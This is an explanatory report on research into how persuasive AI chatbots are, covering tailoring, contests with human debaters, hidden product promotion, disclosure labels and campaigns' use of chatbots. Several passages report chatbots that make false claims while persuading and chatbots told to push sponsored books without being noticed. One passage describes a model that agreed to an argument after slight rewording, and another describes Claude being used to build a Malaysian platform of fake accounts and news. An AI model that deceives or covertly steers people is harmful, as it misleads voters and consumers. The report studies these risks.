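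Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest was to tell the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two used this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI, either to train the model or to choose between its possible replies. The three methods added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and there were enough participants to be confident that the gain was real but small. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

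Other changes generally did more:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

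The reward model was a second model that had learned from earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the same method added only 0.63 points, not much more than personalisation. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably similar in size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to differences in OpenAI's post-training (the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text), the details of which outsiders cannot see.

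The study compared the instruction to use facts with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Asking the model to fit its argument to the audience's moral values, another kind of tailoring, did worse than the plain instruction. This is consistent with the idea that a strong argument is strong for most people.

The 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing about a person before the conversation begins, which is closer to what a campaign gets from buying data. Even the "untailored" models could read a person's replies and adapt to them, and the experiment doesn't show how much they gained by doing so.

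### The cost in accuracy

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. But many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Telling the models to use facts made them less accurate. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than ten to more than 25. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims, up from about two. This version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older GPT-4o. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their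 claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. A campaign could reduce this problem by supplying the facts itself, as the library volunteers could with their budget figures, but a campaign willing to mislead people has little reason to do so.

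### Newer experiments with advertisements and appeals

Some recent work that seems to be about tailoring doesn't test whether it helps. In the first study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people compared personality-tailored advertisements by AI and by human experts. They chose the AI versions 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second study, 800 people compared advertisements that used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, and chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time. Every comparison was between AI and people, and the second study also added pictures, so the results can't show whether a tailored advertisement beats a general one or whether AI does better without tailoring.

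Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, compared tailored messages with general ones and measured real donations. They showed people six short social media posts for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans. The posts were general, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone very different from the reader. Each participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

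In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts each received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain from tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per post. Yet readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the different result must come from the new human-written posts, the new participants or chance. Because six charities competed for the same ten cents, tailoring may have shifted money from the other charities without making anyone give more.

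Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In some conversations, it used analogies to tailor its explanations to the person's work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, tailoring made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone on its own had a similar effect, but an assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as one that was neither.

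The tailored assistant openly mentioned its tailoring, with phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background in", whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had told GPT-4 to hide it. Its answers were also about 21 words longer, and the effect was no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues accounted for length and readability. People's decisions did not depend on the version they saw. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget changed their minds.

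Yazan and colleagues also describe a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, personalisation appeared to be the chatbot's most effective strategy. The fourth added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and there was no significant difference between the groups. The persuasion attributed to personalisation in the earlier experiments would probably have happened without it.

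### Hidden heart-rate and pupil signals

A chatbot could also adapt to how someone is reacting at that moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the sensor readings after each turn. The participants did not know this until halfway through the session.

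Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, on a seven-point scale, when it had the readings. They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers revealed the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers always revealed it halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might also explain the change.

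These effects are large, but 24 people is a very small sample. Wei and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only when it had the readings, so the readings alone may not explain the effects. The chatbot with the readings asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, and people may simply find that style more persuasive.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, its new style would explain the result. If it did worse, the participants' own signals must have been useful. Hackenburg and Margetts made the same check by tailoring messages to the wrong traits.

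### An example with 100,000 recipients

In the UK results, personalising chatbot conversations increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, while instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence increased it by an average of 2.29 points. This suggests that a campaign using a chatbot would gain more from improving its general argument than from tailoring the conversations.

To convert points into people, suppose that opinions run evenly from 0 to 100 and that everyone moves by the same amount. Each point then takes one person in a hundred across the midpoint, so the gains are:

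| Change | Extra people who cross the midpoint | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor the conversation | 430 | 220 to 640 |
| Use more facts and evidence | 2,290 | 1,840 to 2,750 |

The better general argument moves about five times as many people. Both numbers would be higher if many people started near the middle, and lower if most had firm opinions, but the ratio would stay roughly the same.

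Both add to the effect of a chatbot that is simply told to be persuasive, which moved opinions by 8.34 points, or 8,340 people on the same assumption. Tailoring would raise this to about 8,770, and better arguments to about 10,600. For written messages, the equivalent figures from the GPT-4 experiment are 6,200 people for the general message and 4,830 for the tailored one, although that difference may be due to chance.

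Simchon and colleagues made a similar calculation and got a much larger figure for tailoring, 2,490 people in 100,000. This is the number of people whose rating of an advertisement would pass the middle of the persuasiveness scale if it matched their personality perfectly instead of moderately well. The figure is based on ratings of the advertisements and does not compare tailoring with a general message.

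A chatbot can write a thousand versions of a message for almost the same price as one, so tailoring might be worthwhile in a close election even if it wins over only 430 people. But the campaign also has to pay for data, and some of the data will be wrong. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits did 3.08 points worse than general ones. If correct tailoring adds 0.43 points and wrong tailoring subtracts 3.08, the gain disappears once the data are wrong for about one person in eight. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines conversations from one study with written messages from another.

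These numbers also affect the case for OpenAI's ban on matching messages to voters. If the ban is meant to limit how many voters a campaign can persuade, it probably achieves little, because a good general message produces most of the persuasive effect. The objection to targeting a reader because she is lonely still applies, since it does not depend on whether the letter changes her vote.

### From paid participants to real recipients

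Most of these experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and the participants had agreed to read the messages or talk to the chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups, and some used an assistant that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the assistant had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

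The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work because 40% of the people assigned to the assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. If only 1,000 of the campaign's 100,000 recipients were willing to talk to its chatbot, tailoring would win over about four extra people, and better arguments would win over about 23.

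Experiments that pay people to read every message might also hide a benefit of tailoring, because people may be more likely to read a tailored message in the first place. For example, a parent may open an envelope that mentions homework help and throw away one that mentions the library budget. Tailoring may therefore be more useful for getting people to read a message than for persuading them once they do.

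Most of the studies also measured opinions immediately afterwards. In the UK project, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the gain from tailoring faded at the same rate, about 170 of the 430 extra people would be left. Nobody has shown that it fades at that rate, because the follow-up measured the effect of the whole conversation.

The tailored messages were usually based on better data than a real campaign would have. Participants reported their own age, religion and politics, or filled in a personality questionnaire shortly before or after seeing the messages. A campaign may have to rely on old records or guess at personality from online behaviour, as Cambridge Analytica did. The Rome experiment was a little more realistic because it used personality scores that were at least six months old, but those also came from the participants' own answers.

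However, better models may tailor messages better. The GPT-4 experiment used a model from 2023, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models to improve on its result. General messages will probably improve too, so tailoring would become more valuable only if tailored messages improved faster than general ones.

The library volunteers could test this without paying anyone to read the letters. They could randomly split the town's parents into two groups, mail the homework letter to one and a good general letter to the other, and later ask everyone how they planned to vote, including those who had thrown the letter away. The results would then include any advantage from getting the envelope opened. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, they would need about 39,000 parents in each group, far more than a small town has.

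## Experiments on chatbots that do the persuading in conversation

The library volunteers could also let a chatbot talk to residents directly. In recent experiments, chatbots changed more minds than skilled people typing under the same conditions. But the participants had agreed to talk, and most people who see an invitation to chat with a campaign's chatbot ignore the invitation.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

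Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, assigned at random. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

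The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to persuade by giving information. They faced four groups of people:

- 132 ordinary members of the public
- 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them

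The top performers in every group except the first could win up to £1,000. These are the effects on opinion, compared with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI therefore moved opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of these estimates was higher than AI's average.

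For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

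### Speed and volume

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants judged accuracy poorly, as their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

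If volume is the explanation, real campaigners might do somewhat better than the people in these experiments, because they can paste prepared paragraphs into their texts. The platform blocked pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. The experiments also involved strangers communicating only by text, so they don't show how AI would compare with a neighbour talking to someone at the door.

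### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

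The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. It's also much easier to give away part of an unexpected pound than to sign up for a monthly donation.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The donation participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A campaign would have to hold its conversations close to the vote to get most of the benefit.

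### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Most people hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about a policy. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

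*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

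A shift of a few points on a scale rarely changes a vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist who was not part of the team, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that the chatbot changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they viewed their own. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

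They also describe an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which the effects reached double digits. This is the closest match to the library vote, because many residents probably have no settled view on a local tax measure and no party loyalty that commits them to one side.

Here too, the model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts, according to Waldron. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

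All these chatbots had instructions to take a side, which seems to be essential for persuasion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue a position shifted people's attitudes, while models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect.

### Steering shoppers

The same contrast appears in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

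| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who had noticed nothing scored zero.)

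Choosing at random would have produced about 20% sponsored choices, so moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect by itself. The increase came from instructing the models to persuade. They praised the sponsored books and talked down the others by adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of this talking down, but that is only a correlation, since the experiment didn't control when the models did it.

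Participants could swap their book for $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower in the three conditions with a persuading chatbot.

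Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average as good as the rest, and nobody lost much by picking one. A shop whose chatbot promoted the pushchairs with the highest profit margin could harm customers more. But parents might examine a pushchair more carefully than a free novel, and the experiment can't show how much that would protect them.

### Why an earlier review found a tie

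By contrast, a review published months before these results found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. Because the studies used different scales, the review converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

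The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average does not represent a typical case. The models are also old, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The format matters at least as much as the age of the models. Seven of the comparisons tested a single written message, and five of those used messages under 200 words. An AI model limited to one message can't answer an objection or bring up a new fact when the last one fails. It is in much the same position as the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down to human speed, which also tied with people.

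Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic, and found conversations more persuasive than single messages. But they fitted five predictors to only 12 results, and in the same analysis they found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The review is a fair summary of what short messages from early models could do, but it offers little evidence about long conversations with current models.

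### Getting people to talk

Two of the review's comparisons came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The paper follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

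Once people saw the arguments, the chatbots persuaded them about as well as ordinary campaign material did. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, one group talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and the effect had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

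These chatbots had instructions to listen and build rapport, and they wrote only about 50 words per turn, so they made little use of AI's advantage in volume. Newer models do better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the latest ones are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, although how persuasive they are varies by model.

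Getting people to talk to the chatbot is a much bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Suppose a campaign shows that advertisement to 100,000 people. If all of them talked to the chatbot, a 13-point effect would win over 13,000. At the rate on Meta, about 885 would talk to it, and it would win over about 115 of them. About 44 would still be persuaded after five weeks, when the effect was 5 points. In a town with 10,000 voters, the same rates would give the library campaign 88 conversations and four or five votes that lasted five weeks.

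The total effect is the share of people who talk to the chatbot multiplied by how much it persuades them, so doubling either one has the same result. Even these figures are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage, or harder to persuade, than the paid participants who produced the 5-point effect.

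They also estimated the cost of each lasting vote. Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation, depending on the method, which works out to $48 to $74 per vote with a 5-point effect. For video advertisements, they assumed a cost of $50 per thousand views and estimated $100 per vote, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

That comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's experimental effect is assumed to persist in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the comparison uses the lowest, 1%, and applies no discount to the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot. Advertising is also easier to expand, because a campaign can buy millions more views, whereas Prolific has only about 110,000 active users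 in the United States.

### Telling people what they are talking to

Simply knowing that the library campaign's chatbot is an AI would probably not make residents more careful with it. In the tuition experiment, some chatbots claimed to be another human participant and others said they were AI, and both were equally persuasive.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a simple label with a fuller disclosure. In their experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policy positions. (In trial runs, the model refused half the time to argue for one of these, a flat tax, but agreed in all ten attempts after a slight rewording.) One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, stating that their partner was an AI chatbot. The third group's card also stated that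 the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and reproduced the instructions in full, including the order not to reveal its aim.

Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The AI label probably failed to reduce the shift because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

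The full disclosure cut the persuasive effect in half. It also made people argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign. But the disclosure card included several pieces of information, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which ones mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would put many people off, whatever the purpose was. A campaign that was open about its aims would not give that order, so a card that accurately described such a campaign might reduce persuasion less.

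Other experiments suggest that a plainer warning has less effect. According to Nature Asia, the voters in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the Canadians and Poles still moved by about 10 points. In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a useful reduction is possible. The comparison is also less reliable because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

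None of these experiments tested whether naming the sponsor makes a chatbot less persuasive. All of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were told that the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy", and opinions in two of the three groups still shifted by about 13 points. People might react more strongly if they learned that a building contractor had paid for a chatbot named "Pensioners for the Library".

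Anthropic's rule that public-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI therefore helps keep voters from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but it probably doesn't make the chatbot less persuasive. Requiring a chatbot to state its goal seems more likely to reduce its influence. However, residents would also become more resistant to a chatbot that told them only true things about the library's budget. The requirement would work only if the operator described the goal honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

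## Recorded use by campaigns and covert operators

Political consultants in the United States now use chatbots routinely, and in the 2026 midterms some candidates had AI answer voters' text messages. Covert operators have used chatbots to fill fake news sites and, in one case, to build a system that profiled voters in every parliamentary constituency in Malaysia. There is good evidence that these uses occurred, but hardly any on whether they changed votes.

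### Payments to OpenAI

The Washington Post searched the spending reports that US congressional candidates must file and found that 39 candidates had paid for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle, according to Slashdot. Around 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) had also paid OpenAI. The biggest spender, the Republican National Committee, had paid roughly $9,700. Two candidates stated that they had used the subscription for advertising, which the Post considered a breach of OpenAI's rules. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalise messages or create synthetic media, but did not name the software.

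Even if only two people ran for each of the 435 House seats, 39 candidates would be less than 5% of the field. The true share using ChatGPT is almost certainly much higher. A volunteer may use a free account, which wouldn't appear in the filings, and a consultant who writes a candidate's emails with ChatGPT is listed only as a consultant. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI "to write their emails, write their ad copy, write their scripts", but that nobody advertises it. Campaigns have a reason to keep quiet, because voters tend to trust a message less when they know AI wrote it.

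The Post's figures also cover only payments to OpenAI, so they would miss work done with other companies' chatbots. For example, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

Some spending is hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, has complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs, outside groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations whose official addresses are mail centres. If so, the filings don't reveal which firms made the advertisements or what software they used. Consultants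 told the Post they expected campaigns to leave more of their AI-generated advertising to super PACs as the election approached.

A payment also doesn't prove misuse, because a campaign may use its subscription only for the internal work that OpenAI allows. Nor does the amount a campaign spent show how many messages it generated, since a chatbot can write thousands very cheaply.

### What consultants report

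Surveys can pick up use that never appears in a filing. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants. It found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily use was 64% among Republican consultants and 49% among Democratic ones. ChatGPT was still the most common tool, at 74%, but the share using Claude had risen from 10% to 42%.

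The margin of error was just under 7 points in each year, so chance could produce a difference of about 10 points between the two surveys, and the 23-point rise is probably real. But consultants who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, which the margin of error doesn't account for. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, a similar 87% of campaign professionals used AI at least several times a week, compared with 83% who used it weekly in the AAPC survey. However, the Campaigns & Elections survey had only 68 respondents, who were also volunteers.

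The 57% figure is not the share of consultants who use AI to persuade voters. When AAPC asked how AI had been most valuable, members most often named drafting proposals and other internal material, summarising large amounts of text, and brainstorming. Writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals came fifth. This ranking doesn't contradict Wilson, because the most valuable use may not be the most common one. AAPC did not ask how many members used chatbots to choose audience segments or tailor messages to them.

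Some of the internal work does affect targeting. Axios reports that Republican strategists use AI to simulate voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war. If their simulations exaggerate divisions between groups as much as the ones researchers have tested, the strategists could easily give up on voters they might have won.

About 80% of the consultants thought it ethical to use machine learning to find the most persuasive advertisements, but 91% thought it unethical to present invented, AI-generated voters as "typical supporters" without disclosing it. They seem to have looser standards for ordinary disclosure. Anchor Change, a consulting firm whose chief executive helped run the second survey, reports that campaigns disclose their use of AI less often than voters would like.

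### AI that answers voters' texts

Some campaigns also let AI talk to voters. Usually, a person writes and sends the first text, and an AI agent takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that campaigns set up an agent with Convos, one of the companies selling the service, by supplying the candidate's biography, policies and events. Convos encourages clients to mention the AI in the first text.

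Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want. His campaign used AI texting anyway, to make more people feel that someone was listening to them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds.

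Nobody seems to know how many campaigns use chatbots. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for the year. Vendors told NPR that their clients avoid publicity, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they don't know how the public will react. OpenAI forbids public-facing campaign chatbots, so a vendor that follows the rules has to use another company's model for them.

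Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every hundred texts, close to the 0.9% of people who talked to a chatbot after Chen and colleagues advertised it on Meta. The company also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, so most replies presumably go no further than a word or two.

Vector's Marty Santalucia described the service mainly as a way to listen to voters. For example, if retired residents told the library campaign's agent that their real worry was parking, the volunteers could address it. But people who answer political texts probably differ from those who ignore them, so their answers can't replace a poll.

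People who sell AI texting have an interest in making it sound popular, while its critics in the industry often sell a competing service. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting platform, told NPR that he did not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin, whose company serves progressive campaigns, worried that an agent would give false information or that someone would get it to say "pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

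### The Malaysian platform

Covert operators don't file spending reports or answer surveys, so most of what outsiders know about their use of chatbots comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account whose operators used Claude to run a commercial platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform. The operators presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in their own documents they called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

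Claude helped to build its targeting system. The operators loaded census results, electoral data and millions of voter records, and used them to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They concentrated on what Anthropic calls the country's most sensitive faultlines: race, religion and royalty. (Malaysia is a constitutional monarchy with a Malay Muslim majority and large Chinese and Indian minorities.)

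The platform also controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that tracked the views and likes these accounts generated. A user could set the number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. The dashboard for a senior government official's account recorded figures in the millions. Those figures came from the operators' own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

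The platform also included a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote stories from real Malaysian outlets, and the site published them under invented bylines. It ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets too, including Sputnik and Xinhua, with the source removed so that they looked like independent Malaysian journalism.

The operators also produced fake intelligence dossiers containing allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude's research found nothing to support them. Claude refused some requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation. But the operators had a working platform by the time Anthropic removed the account. They had also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

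The profiling resembles how an ordinary campaign combines a voter file with census data, although few campaigns would admit to basing their profiling on racial and religious tension. The clearest differences between this platform and a normal campaign are its fake accounts, invented journalists and false allegations. These are also the activities that Anthropic's current policy most clearly forbids, since the company dropped its rule against voter targeting two months after publishing the case.

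It is unclear how much microtargeting the platform did. Anthropic describes a system for profiling constituencies but gives no example of a message sent to voters in one constituency but not another. Posts on X are a poor way to target a constituency because anyone can see them. The sales material also deserves the scepticism that investigators applied to Cambridge Analytica's, since a company selling election technology has good reason to exaggerate what the technology can do.

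### Fake newsrooms, a fake institute and a cloned activist

In its report, Anthropic traced the French operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The operation sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

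Anthropic calls this "influence-as-a-service" because the network's politics seemed to depend on who was paying. The network focused most clearly on the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 318 articles that mostly supported the government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

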